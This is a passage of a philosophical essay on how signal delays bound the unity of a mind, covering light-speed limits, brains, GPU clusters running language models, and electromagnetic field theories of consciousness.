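| Fastest myelinated fibre | 150 m/s | 7.5 m |
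| Light in optical fibre | 200,000 km/s | 10,000 km |
| Light in a vacuum | 300,000 km/s | 15,000 km |

The last distance matches Sendall's limit and exceeds the Earth's diameter, but light can't pass through the planet. Places on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so a round trip takes at least 133 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 through optical fibre. A mind with a 100-millisecond window therefore couldn't quite cover the Earth. Shainline's suggestion of Earth-wide integration uses a slower rhythm of 4 cycles per second, which allows 250 milliseconds per cycle.

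The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, roughly 26 times the greatest distance in the table. Light takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back, which is far too long for a 100-millisecond window.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how large a system could be if a signal had to make a round trip between any two of its parts within 10 milliseconds. He calculates about 0.11 cubic metres for a biological brain and 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres for an electronic system, about the size of a dwarf planet. If both are spheres, the first is 60 centimetres across and the second about 1,050 kilometres. The volumes differ far more than the widths because volume grows with the cube of width.

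Faster parts would cancel much of this advantage. Shainline expects that optical neurons could oscillate 20 million times a second, and light travels only 15 metres in one of those cycles. At a million cycles per second, light travels 300 metres per cycle, roughly the width of a large data centre.

Shainline also imagines computers built from asteroids. He expects an asteroid belt full of them to be a community of minds, and compares the messages between them to people talking. If two asteroids are a million kilometres apart, a signal takes more than three seconds to travel between them, which is over 3,000 cycles for a mind that oscillates 1,000 times a second.

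A planet-sized system could still combine information at several speeds. Shainline suggests that regions the size of a data centre could each combine information every microsecond, while the whole planet could do it a few times a second. Like Aleph in its higher orbit, such a system might be unified for slow decisions but not for fast ones.

A scattered mind could speed up its local responses by keeping copies of its decision-making system in different places. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that the copies would then have to agree with one another. Computer scientists have proved that when the connection between copies fails, they must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. A scattered mind that acted quickly everywhere would therefore behave more like several minds.

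### The delays that light leaves behind

Light shortens the journey between two parts, but the parts still need time to respond. If a round trip has to finish within a window θ, and the responses take a total time p, the greatest distance is

d = v(θ − p) / 2

If the window is 100 milliseconds and responses take up 20 of them, parts that communicate by light in a vacuum can be up to 12,000 kilometres apart, while parts that use nerves at 10 metres per second can be up to 40 centimetres apart. If the responses took the whole 100 milliseconds, no signal would be fast enough to join two parts separated by any distance.

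This limits how much time light could save inside a skull. Suppose a message passes through six neurons, each of which takes 10 milliseconds to respond, and the axon leading to each neuron adds another 5. The message takes 90 milliseconds. If light replaced the axons, it would still take 60. The change could even disrupt communication. If the rhythms of two areas alternate to suit a 12.5-millisecond delay, removing that delay would make their signals arrive at the worst point in each other's cycles.

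The same is true of Bennett's brain-computer interface in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*. If the processor is three metres away, a signal takes about 15 nanoseconds to travel through the cable each way. Nearly all of the 10-millisecond round trip is processing time at the two ends, so a faster cable would make no practical difference.

Light is not always much faster than electricity, since electrical signals in a good cable also travel at more than half the speed of light. Shainline prefers light on a chip mainly because each extra connection slows an electrical wire down, so an electronic neuron can drive only about ten others directly. Engineers get around this by having many neurons share a line, but then messages have to queue. A pulse of light can divide among thousands of connections. Over short distances, light therefore helps more by reducing queueing than by travelling faster.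 Shainline, Buckley and colleagues (2018) report in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* that every component of an optoelectronic neuron had worked separately, but that nobody had yet shown the components working together.

Some researchers have suggested that brains already send signals by light. Neurons give off a few photons as a by-product of their chemistry, and in 2016 Sourabh Kumar and colleagues calculated that myelin could guide light along an axon. Their calculation doesn't show that neurons use light to communicate. Measurements in rats suggest that each neuron emits only about one photon a minute, whereas neurons can fire many times a second. If the brain has an optical channel, it probably has a very short delay but carries very little information.

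### Computers spread over many chips

In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett uses large language models as a test case, since they already run on many chips joined by fast links. Light in fibre crosses a 100-metre cluster in half a microsecond, so the ratio of the delay to a 100-millisecond window is only 0.000005. If delay were the only obstacle to unity, the cluster would easily be small enough to be one mind.

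But this ratio uses a human integration window. A processor that ticks two billion times a second goes through 2,000 ticks while a signal crosses the cluster and returns. If we compare each tick to a one-millisecond nerve impulse, the cluster resembles a brain whose distant parts take two seconds to exchange signals. A tick may be the wrong comparison, since a model takes many millions of ticks to produce a single word. Nobody knows what a computer's integration window would be, so we can't yet say whether its links are fast relative to that window.

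Bennett doubts that the cluster has a unified experience because it lacks co-instantiation, which is also why he doubts that sequential machines have one. At any tick, the chips update only some of the model's values. Suppose engineers divide a model into eight stages, and each stage processes a word and passes the result to the next. By the time the eighth stage is working on that word, the other seven have moved on to something else, so the eight stages never all work on it at the same time.

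This argument depends on what counts as an ingredient. Chips keep many earlier results in memory, and these stored values are part of the machine's physical state even when they aren't changing. Bennett's broad definition of an ingredient would include them, so values from all eight stages could be present together. If he required ingredients to be active, brains might fail the test too.

Engineers can also split each stage among several chips that work at the same time and repeatedly exchange results. The same model might pass or fail the test depending on how the engineers divided the work, even if its answers were identical. A functionalist would find that hard to accept, but Bennett is open to it because he thinks consciousness may depend on when and where a computation happens as well as on what is computed.

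Fast links also don't determine which information the parts share. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel uses global workspace theory to imagine machines with several overlapping workspaces. A robot might send information about movement to one group of subsystems and information about speech to another, with limited contact between the groups. If it had experiences, they might be only partly unified. He thinks most other theories also allow this, though integrated information theory is an exception. He doesn't discuss signal speed, but his argument would still apply if every link were instantaneous, because the design could still keep some information from some parts.

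Current systems provide an extreme example of this. To save time, a cluster usually processes many users' conversations in one batch. Calculations for two conversations can take place on the same chip in the same microsecond, but nothing in one conversation affects the other. If these calculations produced experiences, the fact that they happened close together on fast hardware would be no reason to think the experiences were unified. The philosopher Derek Shiller put the counting problem in the title of a paper, *How Many Digital Minds Can Dance on the Streaming Multiprocessors of a GPU Cluster?*

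### Does a field bring information together?

Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, uses a planet-sized brain to argue that fast signals aren't enough. Its neurons are those of a human brain, spread through a volume the size of the Earth, with about 10 cubic kilometres for each, and joined by optical fibres. Poom says signals needn't take longer in this brain than in an ordinary one.

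That is too generous, because light would take 64 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter through a fibre, about twice the delay of a typical long connection in an adult's brain. Light would cross a brain 6,000 kilometres wide in the usual 30 milliseconds. Engineers could coil the shorter fibres to preserve the other delays.

Someone who thinks that only delay and connection matter should accept that this brain could have one experience. Poom doubts it, because each neuron responds only to the signals it receives, not to the state of the whole brain. Since this is also true of neurons in a skull, Poom concludes that nerve signals alone don't unify our experience either, and that the brain's electromagnetic field does.

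The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has defended a theory of this kind for over two decades. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) begins with an AND gate, a computer component that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. By the time the output appears, the inputs may already have changed, and one output bit can't encode both of them. So there may be no moment when the two pieces of information exist together in one physical thing. McFadden calls this way of combining information integration in time.

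McFadden thinks neurons work in the same way. By the time one neuron helps someone name a face, the neurons that detected the eyes and hair may be responding to something else. But in an electromagnetic field, contributions from many sources add together at every point at once. He calls this integration in space and believes experience requires it.

Jones and Hunt (2023) offer another motivation for field theories in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*. They argue that the circuits for colour and shape have few direct connections, and that there is no central area where all visual information meets. A field wouldn't need such an area to combine the information.

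However, adding contributions also loses information. If two sources contribute 3 and 5 at some point, the total is the same as if they had contributed 6 and 2. At any instant, the electric field at a point has only one strength and direction, so it can't encode all its sources, just as the output of an AND gate can't encode both inputs. McFadden compares the field to a television broadcast that a thousand people can watch on their phones in different places. But each phone has to record the signal over a stretch of time to recover the picture, which is integration in time.

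McFadden could reply that the experience belongs to the whole pattern of the field, and that nothing has to read the pattern from a single point. He would then need to explain why a pattern spread across a field is one thing, while a pattern spread across neurons isn't. He says fields are always unified, but he also says the universe has only one electromagnetic field. If being in the same field were enough to unify experiences, all people's experiences would be unified.

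Poom acknowledges that field theories need to specify where one subject ends. The boundary might follow from the shape of the field, or from a threshold in its strength or coherence. An older paper, *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing*, objects that McFadden never explains exactly how the information in the field is related to consciousness.

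### Do the brain's fields affect its neurons?

If the field had no effect on neurons, it couldn't influence what people do or what they say about their experiences. McFadden thinks it does affect them, by acting on channels in their membranes that open or close in response to voltage. There is now good evidence that weak fields can alter neural activity.

Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, describe experiments in which an electric field of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre changed network activity in slices of brain tissue. Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, cites evidence that a field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre can influence when neurons fire. According to *Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity*, fields of 1 to 2 millivolts per millimetre measurably shift the voltage across a neuron's membrane without directly making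 the neuron fire.

These fields seldom make neurons fire on their own because they are too weak. As a rough calculation, a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre produces a difference of half a millivolt over half a millimetre, while a resting neuron typically needs a change of around 15 millivolts to fire. The field can still make an impulse slightly earlier or later, or trigger one in a neuron that was already about to fire.

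Some neurons have a structure that strengthens the effect. In the cerebellum, basket cells form a cap around part of another type of neuron, the Purkinje cell. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* explains that the cap confines electrical currents and makes the Purkinje cell more sensitive to them, so a basket cell can inhibit it very quickly. This is good evidence that brains use fields to send some signals, but these fields link neighbouring cells and don't unify the whole brain.

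Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut a slice of hippocampus in two and found that slow waves of activity could still pass from one piece to the other when the pieces were very close together. Hunt and MacIver report that the waves crossed gaps of up to 0.4 millimetres, which synapses can't cross, and regard this as proof that electric fields alone can carry information between neurons.

But the waves travelled at only about 0.1 metres per second. At that speed a signal would take 1.5 seconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain, twice as long as through the thinnest bare fibres. Each patch of tissue had to become active before its field could affect the next, so the neurons' response time limited the wave's speed.

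Advocates of field theories often emphasize how fast the field spreads. Hunt gives a speed of about 50 kilometres per second, while Hunt and MacIver say it spreads at the speed of light. At either speed, a change in the field would cross the brain within about three microseconds. Hunt describes the field as 5,000 times faster than nerve impulses, but that figure is for impulses travelling at 10 metres per second. For impulses at 100 metres per second, the ratio is only 500.

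But neurons can't respond as quickly as the field changes. When Angelique Arvanitaki studied electrical effects between neighbouring giant axons in the 1940s, the responses took 2 to 5 milliseconds. So replacing nerve signals with fields, like replacing them with light, would leave most of the processing time unchanged.

### Outside fields and divided brains

If experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, we might expect strong outside fields to change experience. The magnetic field in an MRI scanner is more than a trillion times as strong as the brain's own, but people inside one still see, hear and think normally.

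Defenders of field theories have several replies. McFadden cites Susan Pockett, another field theorist, who points out that outside fields usually lack the right strength or frequency to alter the brain's electrical rhythms. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes another reply, that the brain's conductive fluid protects it from outside fields. McFadden adds that rapidly changing magnetic pulses do affect thought and perception. He expects outside fields to disrupt thoughts but not to produce coherent ones, because they lack the patterns that brains have evolved to use.

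These replies explain why an MRI scanner's steady field leaves neurons largely unaffected. But if an experience is the field in someone's brain, the scanner changes that field whether or not the neurons respond. McFadden can avoid this problem because he counts only changes in the field that are strong enough to affect firing. The field then contributes to experience by letting neurons influence one another, which makes it much more like another kind of link between them.

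In 1951, Karl Lashley and colleagues tried to disrupt the brain's own electric fields by putting metal pins and strips of gold foil in the visual cortex of monkeys. The monkeys could still see normally, and Lashley concluded that such electric currents weren't important for integrating brain activity. Hunt and MacIver reply that the metal couldn't have removed fields that extend throughout the tissue.

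Poom makes a similar point about experiments with insulating mica plates, and adds that an animal might behave normally even if its experience had changed. That is possible, but it makes field theories difficult to test in animals, because if normal behaviour after an operation doesn't count against a theory, altered behaviour is also weaker evidence for it.

Split-brain patients raise a different problem. Surgeons cut the nerve fibres between the hemispheres but not the electromagnetic field, so a field theory might seem to predict that experience would stay unified. McFadden answers that fields fade quickly with distance. He estimates that the field of a single firing neuron reaches only about 0.08 millimetres, enough to affect at most 200 other neurons. In his account, conscious information needs relays of synchronized neurons to cross the brain, and the surgery cuts those relays.

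This is a reasonable answer, but it means the hemispheres depend on nerve fibres for their unity. If signals through those fibres took a second to cross, the field on one side would be a second behind the other. Conduction delay therefore still matters in McFadden's theory, even though the fields themselves spread almost instantly.

Poom suggests instead that the fields of slow rhythms might bridge the gap, while those of fast rhythms can't. A patient could then keep a single experience of space but be unable to combine details from the two sides. So the two field theories make different predictions about the same patients, partly because the relevant fields reach different distances in each theory.

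### Private lines and broadcasts

Field theories give synchrony a role it doesn't have in most other theories. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* explains that the fields of synchronized neurons reinforce one another, while those of neurons firing out of step tend to cancel. If 10,000 similar neurons fire in step, their combined field can be up to 10,000 times as strong as one neuron's. If they fire at random times, it is typically only about 100 times as strong, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number.

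Seizures are a difficulty because they involve strong synchrony but often make people unconscious. McFadden replies that when huge numbers of neurons do the same thing, the field contains too little information about the world to support consciousness. Consciousness would therefore require the neurons to produce a field that is varied as well as strong.

The direction in which neurons point also matters. Two brains could have the same connections and signal delays, but with the neurons in one lined up so that their fields add together, and those in the other pointing in random directions so that their fields largely cancel. If unity depends on the exchange of nerve signals, both brains could be equally unified. According to Poom, an arrangement whose fields only cancel wouldn't produce any conscious experience, even if its parts affected one another in a similar way.

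Both brains use electromagnetism, so that can't explain this difference. Hunt and MacIver point out that a nerve impulse is an electromagnetic process that moves along the membrane of an axon. The light in an optical fibre is an electromagnetic wave. The brain's overall field differs from both because it spreads to everything nearby, whereas axons and optical fibres deliver signals to particular targets. Field theorists therefore need to show that broadcasting a signal can unify experience when sending it to particular targets can't.

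McFadden's view of computers depends on the same distinction. He argues that no computer that works only through conventional circuits will ever be conscious, however fast it becomes. As evidence, he says that computers show no sign of general intelligence and can't, for example, work out how to free a rope caught in a bicycle's wheel. Today's language models answer questions like this easily on ordinary chips. This undermines the idea that such problem-solving needs a conscious field, though it doesn't show that the models are conscious.

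McFadden thinks a computer that used its own electromagnetic field might be conscious, and he describes a chip that may have used one by accident. Researchers at the University of Sussex tested thousands of generations of random circuit designs, keeping those that were better at telling two tones apart. The final circuit worked less well without certain components, even though no wires connected them to its inputs or outputs. Electromagnetic coupling is a plausible explanation. But if a few extra wires could have carried the same influence, the field helped only by connecting the components.
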